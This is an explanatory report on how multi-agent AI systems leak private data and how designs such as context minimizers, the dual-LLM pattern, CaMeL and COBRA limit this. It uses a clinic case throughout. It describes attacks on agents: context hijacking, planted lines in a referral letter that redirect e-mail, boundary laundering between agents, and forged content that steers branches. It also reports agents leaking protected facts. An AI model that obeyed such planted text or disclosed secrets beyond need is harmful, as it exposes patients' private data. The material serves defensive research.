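Wang and colleagues also ran a live test with two agents using OpenAI's o3. One person's agent sent a request to another person's agent, which answered from its owner's e-mail and notes. PrivacyChecker reduced the leak rate from 24.3% to between 6.7% and 8.7%, depending on where it was installed. In harder cases, where the agent had three tools instead of two, the rate with PrivacyChecker was still 16.7%. The test covered replies to an outsider, so applying its results to an orchestrator's instructions is an inference, and privacy prompts hardly reduced internal leaks in AgentLeak.

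Agents find it even harder to keep a secret when it affects what they are trying to achieve. In each of the 200 scenarios in *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiated on behalf of three to seven parties with conflicting interests. In one version, each agent had to work out which of its facts were private, while in the other the prompt listed the facts it must not disclose and the penalties for doing so.

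The explicit list reduced leaks from 35.1% to 25.0% of the private facts for GPT-5, from 35.7% to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and from 56.0% to 50.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate under explicit instructions, but its detailed results show 25.0%.)

Most of these leaks were hints. GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0% of the private facts in full when it had the list. The scenarios make some hinting almost unavoidable, because an agent that must insist on a quick deal without saying why will eventually seem to be in a hurry. The clinic's scheduler should leak less than these negotiators because it can book a visit without the diagnosis, but an agent that negotiates with an insurer over the price of Ruiz's treatment might not.

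An instruction to be discreet is therefore worth including, since it takes little effort to add and usually helps, but it does not justify giving an agent a secret it doesn't need.

### Results on newer models

Gupta and colleagues tested eight more recent models, including Kimi-K3, on tasks that agents can always complete without disclosing anything improper. Even the best models did not reliably withhold improper information, and they passed it on more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was plainly unrelated. The clinic's long message to the scheduler fits that pattern, since it included the diagnosis to explain the hurry.

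Ogundoyin and Ikram ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.7-Flash in teams of four to ten agents. They added agents to the original scenarios and counted how often a protected fact reached an added agent that had no right to it. This happened in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini and 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

Gemini has a low average leak rate, but it leaks some kinds of information much more often than others. In one of the team layouts, it forwarded structured identifiers such as social security numbers and dates of birth in at most 3.7% of cases, compared with 36.4% for internal notes and 63.6% for criminal history. Ruiz's diagnosis is closer to the notes and criminal history than to the identifiers, so a clinic that tested this model only with fake insurance numbers could easily conclude that its patients' secrets were safe.

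### The questions that draw out a secret

A test's result also depends on what the agents talk about. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations of up to 20 turns and sorted the turns by type, such as handing over a case, explaining a decision or correcting an error. One type was the confirmation question, in which one agent asks another to confirm, deny or restate a particular value. At the clinic, the scheduler might ask, "Is this the patient with hepatitis C?"

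Confirmation questions led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with between 0.9% and 2.7% for every other type of turn. They accounted for about 8% of the turns but 58% of the disclosures. A tester could therefore make the same team look discreet or careless by changing how many of these questions the script contains. It is better to report a rate for each type of turn, then estimate from real logs how often the agents ask one another to confirm things.

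These questions also make leaks harder to detect. If the orchestrator answers "Yes, that's right," it discloses the diagnosis without stating it. Exact matching will miss this leak, and a judge that reads only the reply probably will too, so the judge needs to see the question as well. The script should also include wrong guesses. An orchestrator that denies every wrong diagnosis but declines to comment on the right one has revealed the answer, and a test with only correct guesses would record its silence as a success.

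Test conversations must also be long enough to catch late leaks. Leaving aside tool calls and memory, two-thirds of first disclosures came within the first three turns, so a short test finds most of the leaks. But 22% came between the tenth and twentieth turns, and a clinic whose agents work on a case all day would need to test for those too.

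## Dividing the work so that each agent receives less

If the clinic finds in testing that agents receive facts they do not need, it can change how it divides the work. It has to decide which fields each subtask needs, who writes the delegation message, whether a subagent inherits the conversation, what else the subagent can read, and what the subagent sends back.

### Fields and the order of the work

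The clinic's table is based on one division of the work, and a different division could turn some "yes" entries into "no". The billing agent has Ruiz's free times only because the insurer approves visits for particular dates. If the scheduler booked the visit before the billing agent asked for approval, the billing agent would need only the booked date. The letter writer has the diagnosis to explain how to prepare for treatment. If the clinic kept a standard leaflet for each treatment, ordinary code could attach the right one, and the letter writer wouldn't need the diagnosis.

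Both changes have drawbacks. If the insurer refuses, the clinic now has to cancel a booked visit, and a leaflet can't address one patient's particular worries.

Adding agents does not always help either. A fourth subagent for appointment reminders would need Ruiz's name, phone number and appointment time, all of which the scheduler already has. The clinic may as well have the scheduler send the reminders.

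### Who writes the delegation message

According to Anthropic, the main model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, receives the user's full request and writes the subagent's task from it. The model writes this message even when the user picks the subagent by name. The message could follow Anthropic's advice on good delegation and still mention hepatitis C.

The clinic could replace the free prose with a form:

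> Task: book a follow-up visit
> Patient: [name]
> Text the confirmation to: [phone number]
> Free: [times]
> Length: 15, 30 or 60 minutes
> Priority: routine or earliest available
> Reply: date and time, or "no opening"

Code fills the bracketed fields from the patient's record, and the orchestrator chooses only the length and priority, so it has nowhere to write the diagnosis. "Earliest available" still reveals that the visit is urgent, but the scheduler needs to know that.

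The form fails when a patient needs something its designer did not foresee, such as an interpreter. A box for notes would solve that problem but let information leak again, so it is better to add a field for interpreters.

### Fresh and inherited contexts

A subagent may start with a fresh context, as in LangChain's isolated mode, or inherit the conversation, as in LangChain's fork mode. Which of these happens depends on the product, and often on which of its features the developer uses. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an agent called as a tool sees no history, but an agent that takes over the conversation receives the caller's full working context by default (Lin, 2025, *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*). According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent that takes over a conversation in the company's Agents SDK also receives the full context unless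 the developer adds a filter.

| Product and feature | What the receiving agent starts with by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | A task message, the project's instruction files and the repository's status |
| Claude Code, fork | The entire conversation |
| LangChain's Deep Agents | The task description |
| Google ADK, agent called as a tool | Specific instructions and any files it needs |
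| Google ADK, transfer | The caller's full working context |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | The entire previous conversation |
| OpenAI Responses API and Agents API, subagent | A bounded task in its own context |

Claude Code's ordinary subagents all receive the facts in the project's instruction files, except for two built-in types and any that the developer exempts, so they are not completely isolated. The model can also start a fork on its own. Anthropic made this the default in stages over successive releases, so a team that has checked the defaults may need to check again. A clinic that used Claude Code would want to turn forks off.

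Settings can also do less than their names suggest. ADK's "none" option removes prior history from what an agent receives, but Google's *IncludeContents* notes that the agent's system instruction and tools stay the same. In the forum post *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*, one developer reported that the previous agent's output still arrived with the option on. The report is unconfirmed, but anyone can test it by recording the exact text the second agent receives.

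### What a subagent can reach and what it returns

A subagent with a fresh context can still look up information it wasn't given. In Claude Code, subagents by default keep the main conversation's connections to outside services. If one of those services is the patient database, the scheduler can read Ruiz's diagnosis there. OpenAI explains that subagents in its Agents API share the orchestrator's files and inherit its credentials for outside tools. The clinic should therefore give the scheduler a tool that returns open slots and no tool that returns patient records.

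An agent may also be able to see other agents' instructions. OpenAI's Responses API gives both the orchestrator and the subagents an action that lists every agent with its latest task message. If the letter writer's task message mentions hepatitis C, the scheduler could apparently read that message by listing the agents.

Reusing an agent carries facts from one task to the next. A resumed Claude Code subagent keeps its full history, so a scheduler resumed for the next patient would still have Ruiz's details. Starting a new scheduler for each patient avoids this.

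Replies need limits as well. Claude Code scans a subagent's report for text that imitates instructions, but the scan does not remove anything or look for secrets. The clinic's code could accept only a date and time or "no opening" from the scheduler, and only "approved" or "refused" from the billing agent. The billing agent could not then mention that Ruiz owes money from last year.

UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, recommends passing files between agents instead of summaries, because each retelling loses details, starting with sources and qualifiers. This helps accuracy, but every agent that opens a file receives all the facts in it. The clinic can preserve accuracy and still limit what each agent receives by having code produce a separate file for each recipient.

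### Isolation that saves space and isolation that keeps secrets

Most of these products isolate subagents to save space in the context window. Lin gives three reasons for limiting context: long contexts are slow and expensive, irrelevant material distracts the model, and even the largest context eventually fills up. A developer with these aims removes long logs and old search results, but has little reason to remove a short private detail such as "hepatitis C", which takes up almost no space.

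The two aims also lead to different treatment of stored data. ADK keeps large files outside the context, shows the agent each file's name and a short summary, and lets the agent load the full file when needed. This saves space, but an agent that can load Ruiz's file has access to her diagnosis even before loading it. To protect a secret, the developer also has to remove the agent's permission to load the file that contains it.

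### Context minimizers

The clinic can write its table by hand because its agents do a few fixed jobs. A general assistant faces far more combinations of task and data. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, proposed having a language model choose the fields. This model, the context minimizer, works before the agent talks to anyone outside:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a restaurant table.
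2. The minimizer reads the task and the user's data, and selects the fields that the task requires.
3. A second model receives only those fields and talks to the restaurant.

If the restaurant asks for something else, the second model does not have it. Only the user can release more data, by changing the task.

The design is meant to counter an attack that Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents circumstances that seem to justify disclosure. In one example, the outsider claims that aliens have invaded and that the user's data will help save the Earth. A single message of this kind reduced the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97%, with a small loss of usefulness.

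The tests involved one personal agent answering one question from an outsider, with invented user profiles already divided into named fields. Applying the results to a team is an inference that depends partly on who supplies the task. AirGapAgent's minimizer is safe from the outsider because the user supplies the task. At the clinic, the task would come from an orchestrator that has read the referral letter. A line planted in the letter could lead the orchestrator to request "a visit that requires the full medical history", and the minimizer would then select the full history. The task description should instead come from clinic staff or a fixed list.

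A minimizer can also be wrong about what a task requires. The clinic could use its table to limit what each agent may receive and have the minimizer select within that limit. The minimizer could still withhold a useful fact or send an unnecessary one, but it could not send the scheduler a diagnosis.

Later systems make the selection in other ways. Ogundoyin and Ikram review several, including 1-2-3-Check and GAMA. 1-2-3-Check uses separate agents to extract information, check it and act on it, while GAMA keeps the raw data in a private workspace.

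Ogundoyin and Ikram's own system, RECONS, filters messages after an agent has written them. It detects protected values and disguises or removes those the recipient may not have. In tests on 405 scenarios, 29% of the values that RECONS should have hidden still reached an unauthorized recipient, compared with 97% without a filter. Removing every detected value, regardless of recipient, let 28% through but preserved only 20.5% of the permitted disclosures, while RECONS preserved 94.1%. That advantage is less certain than it looks, because only 303 disclosures were permitted. Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that 0% were preserved without a filter, which makes no sense under their definition.

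Detection was the main weakness. The detector had missed 95.5% of the values that got through, and facts that depend on meaning, such as diagnoses, got through 55.7% of the time. Leaving the diagnosis out of the scheduler's message avoids this problem, because no program then has to recognize it in prose.

### Whether the layout of the team matters

Each added agent is another possible recipient of protected facts. To measure the effect of adding agents, Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in six layouts. They began with one coordinator and one worker, then added agents that had no permission to see the protected facts. In the star layout, one coordinator directed six workers. In the peer-to-peer teams, every agent could message every other. The hierarchy had a root, two sub-coordinators and four workers.

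| Layout | Agents | Scenarios in which a protected fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and worker | 2 | 0% |
| Star | 7 | 34.4–38.6% |
| Peer-to-peer | 4, 7 or 10 | 43.1–47.8% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9–52.2% |

The ranges cover runs with no attacker and runs under two kinds of attack. The two-agent team's rate is 0% by definition because it has no added agents, so only the comparison among larger teams is informative. Among those teams, the number of agents made little difference. With no attacker, the rate was 45.6% for four peers and 44.7% for ten.

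In every layout, between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had at least one unauthorized disclosure anywhere. The larger teams did not leak in noticeably more scenarios, but their leaks reached more agents. The absolute levels warrant some caution because Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that a protected fact reached an unauthorized recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios, and by their definitions that figure should not exceed the overall disclosure rate.

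The ranking of layouts does not carry over to other software. These runs used Qwen3-32B in the LangGraph framework. With the same model in AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate was only 24.7%, and the peer-to-peer teams were the worst, at up to 37.5%.

A likely reason is how facts travel between agents that are not directly connected. In hierarchy runs where a fact needed at least two steps to reach any added agent, Ogundoyin and Ikram found that it got there in 2.8% of runs with AutoGen and 60.3% with LangGraph. In AutoGen, an intermediate agent has to repeat the fact in a new message. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, so the fact can arrive without being repeated. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation consistent with their data but not proven.

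In a comparison of eight frameworks, AutoGen's leak rate was about 150 times Google ADK's. The exact ratio means little because the four lowest rates were effectively tied, all under 0.7%. The gap between those four frameworks and the other four, which all leaked at least 21%, is much more reliable. ADK had the lowest leak rate even though its documented default is to pass on the full working context when one agent transfers control to another, so documented defaults are a poor guide to measured leakage.

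Hierarchies were among the safer layouts in an earlier experiment. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a private document and had another try to extract the contents by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the private items when every agent was connected to every other, 15.1% in a tree-shaped hierarchy and 13.0% in a chain. The distance between the attacker and the document's holder made a bigger difference than the layout. With the holder at one end of the chain, an attacker next to it recovered 21.8% of the items, and an attacker at the far end recovered 1.3%.

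The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues let each agent see only its neighbours' responses, so a fact spread only if each agent along the way repeated it, as in AutoGen. They also measured what one attacker obtained, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram counted a scenario if any added agent received the fact. Sparse layouts also do not always leak less. With GPT-4o-mini, which leaked little overall, the tree leaked more than the fully connected team at two of the three team sizes.

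The clinic already uses a star arrangement, in which the subagents never message one another. It would lose most of the benefit if it also gave the subagents a shared state containing all the information the orchestrator has.

### The case for sharing the full context

Some developers think giving agents less information is a mistake. Yan (2025), writing for Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argues in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* that agents should share their full histories. Suppose an orchestrator has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that does not move like the one in the game. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that do not fit.

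Sending both subagents the original request would help, but their work could still clash in style because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". The subagent that draws the bird also decides how the game should look, often without stating that decision. Yan therefore recommends a single agent that does the steps in order, with a second model to compress the history if it grows too long.

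Yan was writing about the models of June 2025, and developers have since used parallel subagents much more. Claude Code now runs them in the background by default, and they can start their own subagents. But the popularity of forks suggests that some tasks need the whole history, and OpenAI still recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before.

The argument is strongest for work whose parts must match in ways nobody has written down, such as a program, a visual design or a long document. It is much weaker when one agent needs only a definite answer from another. Yan makes an exception for subagents that answer a well-defined question, and most of the clinic's subtasks are like this. For example, the letter writer needs to know the date of the visit, but not how the scheduler chose it.

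Less context can even improve an agent's work. The UT Austin slides recommend giving a reviewer the finished change without its author's explanation, so that the reviewer has no earlier decisions to defend.

An agent that has received too little may show it in several ways:

- It asks for the missing fact.
- It searches files or databases that its task should not require.
- It repeats another agent's work or contradicts it.
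- It guesses, and returns something plausible but wrong.

The last is the hardest to notice. A scheduler that has not been told Ruiz needs a specialist may book a general doctor and report success. The clinic could avoid this by adding the doctor's name to the form. The scheduler would then have the decision without the full reason for it, although a specialist's name is a clue to the diagnosis.

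The clinic can look for such failures by running the same invented cases with full and reduced contexts and comparing the bookings. It can also add a "missing information" field to the scheduler's reply, where the scheduler would name what it needs. Code would check the table before supplying it. If the request went to the orchestrator instead, the orchestrator might answer with the diagnosis.

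## Keeping the planner away from the secret

A form for delegation messages limits what the orchestrator can pass on, but the orchestrator still has Ruiz's diagnosis in its context, and any free text it writes could include the diagnosis. A stricter design keeps the diagnosis out of the orchestrator's context too, so the orchestrator can't reveal it when delegating work.

### Two models and a controller

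Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models (a planner and a quarantined model) and an ordinary program called the controller. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the actions. The quarantined model has no tools and reads e-mails, web pages and any other content that might be hostile. The controller carries out the planner's actions, stores each result under a variable name, and gives the planner only the name. To have the quarantined model read a result, the planner puts the name in its instruction, and the controller replaces the name with the content.

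Suppose a receptionist asks for the right preparation leaflet to be sent to Ruiz. The clinic has twelve leaflets, and its doctors write their notes in free text, so code alone can't choose the leaflet. The orchestrator acts as the planner, and the controller already holds the leaflet titles under the name LIST.

| Step | What the planner reads | What the planner writes | What the controller does |
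|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Send Ana Ruiz the right preparation leaflet for Thursday's visit." | Fetch the doctor's note on Ana Ruiz and store it as NOTE. | Fetches and stores the note |
| 2 | "NOTE is ready." | Ask the quarantined model which leaflet in LIST fits the patient in NOTE. Store the answer as TITLE. | Fills in both texts, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer |
| 3 | "TITLE is ready." | Send the leaflet named TITLE to the address on file for Ana Ruiz. | Finds the leaflet and the address, and sends it |
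| 4 | "Sent." | The leaflet is on its way. | Shows this reply to the receptionist |

The planner also has its standing instructions and a list of tools. The quarantined model runs only in step 2, and this message is its whole context:

> Which of these leaflets fits this patient? Reply with the title only. Leaflets: Preparing for a colonoscopy; Starting tablets for hepatitis C; [ten more titles]. Doctor's note: Ana Ruiz, newly diagnosed with hepatitis C. Start twelve weeks of antiviral tablets. Nervous about side effects.

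It answers "Starting tablets for hepatitis C", which the controller stores as TITLE. At the end of the task the planner's context contains Ruiz's name, the day of her visit and some variable names, but not her diagnosis. The planner would have seen the diagnosis if the receptionist had typed "send Ruiz the hepatitis C leaflet", because the pattern treats the user's own words as safe for the planner to read.

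### What changes when the aim is secrecy

Willison designed the pattern to stop planted text from steering an assistant's actions. A hostile e-mail may take over the quarantined model, but that model can't act, and its output never reaches the model that can. In Willison's example, the quarantined model summarizes an e-mail and the controller shows the summary to the user, who is entitled to read the whole e-mail. At the clinic, the answer might go to another agent that isn't entitled to read everything the quarantined model read.

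In the basic pattern, the planner can leak a secret it has never read. It could write "ask the scheduler to book a visit about TITLE", and the controller would replace TITLE with "Starting tablets for hepatitis C". To prevent this, the controller has to look up the recipient in the clinic's table before it replaces a name with its content.

Willison makes one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the quarantined model's output. If the answer must come from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it does and then show it to the planner. This check is a reasonable defense against injection, because a category name can't contain a planted instruction. It may not protect secrecy at all, because the category can itself be the secret, as when the quarantined model picks "hepatitis C" from a list of twelve diagnoses.

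The quarantined model is also a recipient, since it reads the diagnosis in full. The clinic therefore has to trust whoever runs it and stores its logs, and should start it afresh for each patient. Putting a secret in the same query as untrusted text adds another risk. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, assumes that an attacker can make the answer depend on everything in the query, including any secrets. Suppose the controller gives the quarantined model both the referral letter and Ruiz's record, and asks only for the referring doctor's e-mail address. A line planted in the letter could make the model answer with an address at the attacker's domain that spells out the diagnosis, and the next e-mail sent there would deliver the diagnosis to the attacker. If the query contained only the letter, the answer could not include anything from the record.

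A few designers have made secrecy their starting point. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the planner is a powerful model in someone else's data centre and the private files are on the user's machine. Local software extracts the objects that matter for planning, removes identifying details, replaces specific descriptions with general ones, and finally puts the result into a fixed format. The remote planner sees only this simplified map of the files and a list of permitted operations. The local software then checks the plan and carries it out on the real files. It also limits how much the planner may learn about any one object over repeated requests.

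In 60 tasks with four different planners, the system disclosed none of the listed sensitive items and lost less than 2.2% of its usefulness. The map's shape can still suggest what sort of project it describes, and Yu and colleagues say they can limit this inference but not necessarily eliminate it. A map of Ruiz's case that linked a patient to a liver specialist and an expensive prescription would have the same problem. The tests also used only one remote planner at a time, so the use of such maps between an orchestrator and its subagents is inferred rather than tested.

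### The wrong recipient

The dual-LLM pattern protects the planner's choice of actions but not the values those actions use, as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) points out. Willison (2025) recounts the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's e-mail address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and a line planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the planner's steps and sends the document to the attacker.

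The clinic could make the same mistake if Ruiz had a new e-mail address and the only copy was in the referral letter. CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed, is meant to catch it. The planner writes the whole task as a short program, in a restricted version of the Python programming language, before the system has read any of the data:

```
letter  = get_referral_letter("Ana Ruiz")
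address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the patient's e-mail address.", letter)
note    = get_doctors_note("Ana Ruiz")
title   = ask_quarantined_model("Which leaflet fits?", note, leaflet_list)
send_email(to=address, attachment=get_leaflet(title))
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and attaches tags called capabilities to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions, as in Denning's join.

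| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| letter | The referring surgery | Letter writer, Ruiz |
| address | The letter | Letter writer, Ruiz |
| note | The clinic's records | Letter writer, Ruiz |
| title and leaflet | The note and the leaflet list | Letter writer, Ruiz |

Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as small functions that receive the requested call, its arguments and their tags, then allow or deny the call and give a reason. The clinic's e-mail policy could require the recipient to be one of the attachment's permitted readers. The attacker is not a permitted reader of the leaflet, so the interpreter would refuse to send the e-mail.

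The policy would also refuse Ruiz's real new address until somebody at the clinic had recorded it as hers. The system could ask the receptionist to approve each unfamiliar address, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests, and Willison adds that they may end up approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody has to write and update the policies.

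A message to another agent can go through the same check as an e-mail, which helps agents keep secrets from one another. For example, a policy on the tool that writes to the scheduler could block any value that the scheduler may not read. The basic pattern has no such check on recipients. The separation could also improve privacy outside the team. The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so a smaller model running on the clinic's own computers might be good enough. The company that runs the planner would then receive the receptionist's request but none of the patient's records.

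A policy takes effect only when the program reaches the tool it covers, so a program with a forbidden last step can run almost to the end before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the order of the steps and the origin of the values before the program runs. If the check finds a forbidden path, the system describes it to the planner, which can rewrite the program.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

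Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Girrens and Wang also used. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's published code on 629 attacked tasks and 97 ordinary ones. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

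Some of the loss may come from the adapter that connected CaMeL to the benchmark in the rerun, and some probably comes from the policies. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching the policies on halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Researchers who care mainly about planted instructions can leave them off, because separating the two models already prevents an outsider from adding actions to the plan. A clinic that has to keep a diagnosis from the scheduler needs them on, because only the policies check who receives a value, so it should expect the lower completion rate.

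The policies also depend on accurate tags. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data rather than instructions, like the false address in the referral letter. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies. With the policies on, the rate fell only to 23.1%, because the software dropped the warning tags from values that the quarantined model had extracted. A stricter version stopped every attack. Garby and colleagues found other leaks in CaMeL's tracking, so a clinic would need to test the interpreter as well as write the policies.

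### Passing values between agents

AgentDojo tests one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents isn't safe just because every agent in it runs CaMeL. In the paper's example, an orchestrator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside address. The planners of the orchestrator and the database agent never saw this instruction, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its written request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added an e-mail to the outside address.

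Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next. A secret can cross the same way without an attacker. If the orchestrator's program tells the scheduler to "book a visit about" whatever is in the doctor's note, the scheduler's planner will read about hepatitis C even though the orchestrator's planner never did.

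Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to a subagent into a message, which the subagent's planner reads, and a set of named variables, which its program can use but its planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so data from outside has to be passed as a variable, with its tags still attached. In the clinic's case, the orchestrator's message would be "send the patient the attached leaflet", and the leaflet would be a variable.

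Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have worked.

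On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning without seeing the data rather than from the extra rule about messages.

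These experiments are the best evidence about CaMeL between agents, but they tested planted instructions rather than secrecy. Every agent ran without policies, and only in teams where each subagent has a single superior. Since the tags stay attached when data passes between agents, a policy on reader sets should work across a team too, but the experiments didn't test this. A variable is hidden from the scheduler's planner, but the scheduler's program can still pass it to a tool or to its own quarantined model. Under need-to-know, the clinic should therefore put the check in the orchestrator's interpreter, which should refuse to hand over the diagnosis at all.

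### When the next step depends on hidden data

The leaflet task suits these designs because its steps are the same whatever the note contains, and only the values differ. Security researchers call such a task data-independent. In a data-dependent task, the hidden data determines what to do next. For example, if the receptionist asks the orchestrator to "do whatever the specialist's letter asks", the planner can't write the steps without reading the letter, which might call for a blood test, a scan or a phone call to a pharmacy.

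Many tasks fall in between, because the planner can foresee the possibilities. It can write a program that books an interpreter if the note mentions one and otherwise goes straight to the leaflet. The software that runs the program picks the branch, and the planner doesn't learn which one ran. Other agents may still infer it from the requests they receive, an implicit flow that hiding data from the planner doesn't prevent. For example, the billing agent could infer it from a request for advance approval.

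Separating the planner from the data makes far more tasks fail when the planner can't foresee the steps. *Trident* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL, running on GPT-4.1, on tasks where the plan depends on the content. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs, or about 10%. In 574 runs its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

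*Trident*'s own system does better, but it shows the same pattern. It completed every run of two data-independent tasks. On 40 tasks that depended partly on the data, it completed between 57% and 74% of runs without an attacker. Performance fell most under attack on tasks that depended fully on the data, where between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded. When a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a letter, a planted instruction looks much like a real one.

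One compromise is to tell the planner that a step failed, but not what the agents found. *Kaer* (2026) describes a planner for teams of agents that works this way. The planner receives a standard failure notice, never an agent's own words, and can then add agents or steps. It solved 8 of 14 difficult tasks with each of two recent models. The tasks it failed typically required information that appeared only at run time, such as where some data was stored. It also missed failures that looked like successes. In a task about customer complaints, the first plan left out some necessary sources, but every agent reported success, so the planner never revised it.

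Failure notices help keep the secret fairly well because they contain so little information, but they still reveal something. If the step "find the hepatitis leaflet" succeeds, the planner can infer that the patient probably has hepatitis, so the clinic would also have to word the steps neutrally.

Alternatively, the clinic could give every step that depends on the letter's contents to an agent that is allowed to read the letter. The letter-writing agent is already allowed to see the diagnosis, so it could read the specialist's requests and decide what to do, provided that its tools can't pass the diagnosis to the other subagents. This keeps the diagnosis in its compartment but gives up the protection against injection, because the same model reads the letter and acts on it. Secrecy and protection against injection can therefore require different divisions of the work, even though the dual-LLM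 pattern seems to provide both.

### Agents that operate a screen

Computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard, can often plan in advance, even though their next click normally depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) showed this with a planner that writes a complete program before it has seen the screen. The program has a branch for each situation the planner can anticipate, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second call checks the description against the expected state, and the interpreter chooses the branch.

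The programs are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent never uses roughly half of what the planner wrote. Even so, the whole system used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES, a related design by Costa and colleagues that consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. It completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the separation. That figure is generous because a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 tasks, or 28%. The choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of model reading the screen, so better planners may raise these numbers.

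The system's main remaining weakness is branch steering, as Foerster and colleagues call it. An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still be able to influence which branch runs. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program contains a routine step for closing such notices, the quarantined model reports the position of the fake one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model to check, did not reliably stop these attacks.

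At the clinic, a program might have the agent send Ruiz's full record to another practice if the referral letter shows she has moved there. An attacker could exploit this with a forged letter that states she has moved, even if the letter contains no instructions. The clinic should therefore assume that an outsider can trigger any branch whose condition depends on an outsider's text, and leave out any branch it wouldn't want an outsider to trigger.

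*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) measured the problem. Steering succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the January system, compared with 67 of 74 against an agent with no separation. The paper's own system, COBRA, has the planner decide in advance which sites, operations and values each branch may use, and checks outgoing requests against those limits. None of the 199 attacks in the paper's benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the January system's performance on ordinary tasks.

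COBRA would stop the forged letter if the branch listed the practices that may receive a record. It would do less to prevent over-sharing, because it can't check the meaning of free text. If a branch allows the agent to write to the scheduler, the message could still mention hepatitis C.

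## Tracking labels while the agents run

CaMeL can track where each value came from because its planner writes the whole program before the system reads any data. In most agents, however, the model chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. Developers can still track labels in such an agent if the software around the model labels everything that enters its context. Security researchers call this taint tracking, and it runs from each source, where labelled data enters the system, to each sink, where data leaves or has an effect.

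### The basic algorithm

Costa and colleagues describe the basic version as a loop:

1. Each item brings a label when it enters the context. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally count as trusted and public. A tool's result takes its label from the data the tool read.
2. The software joins the labels of everything in the context.
3. It puts the joined label on whatever the model writes next, since any part of the context may have influenced it.
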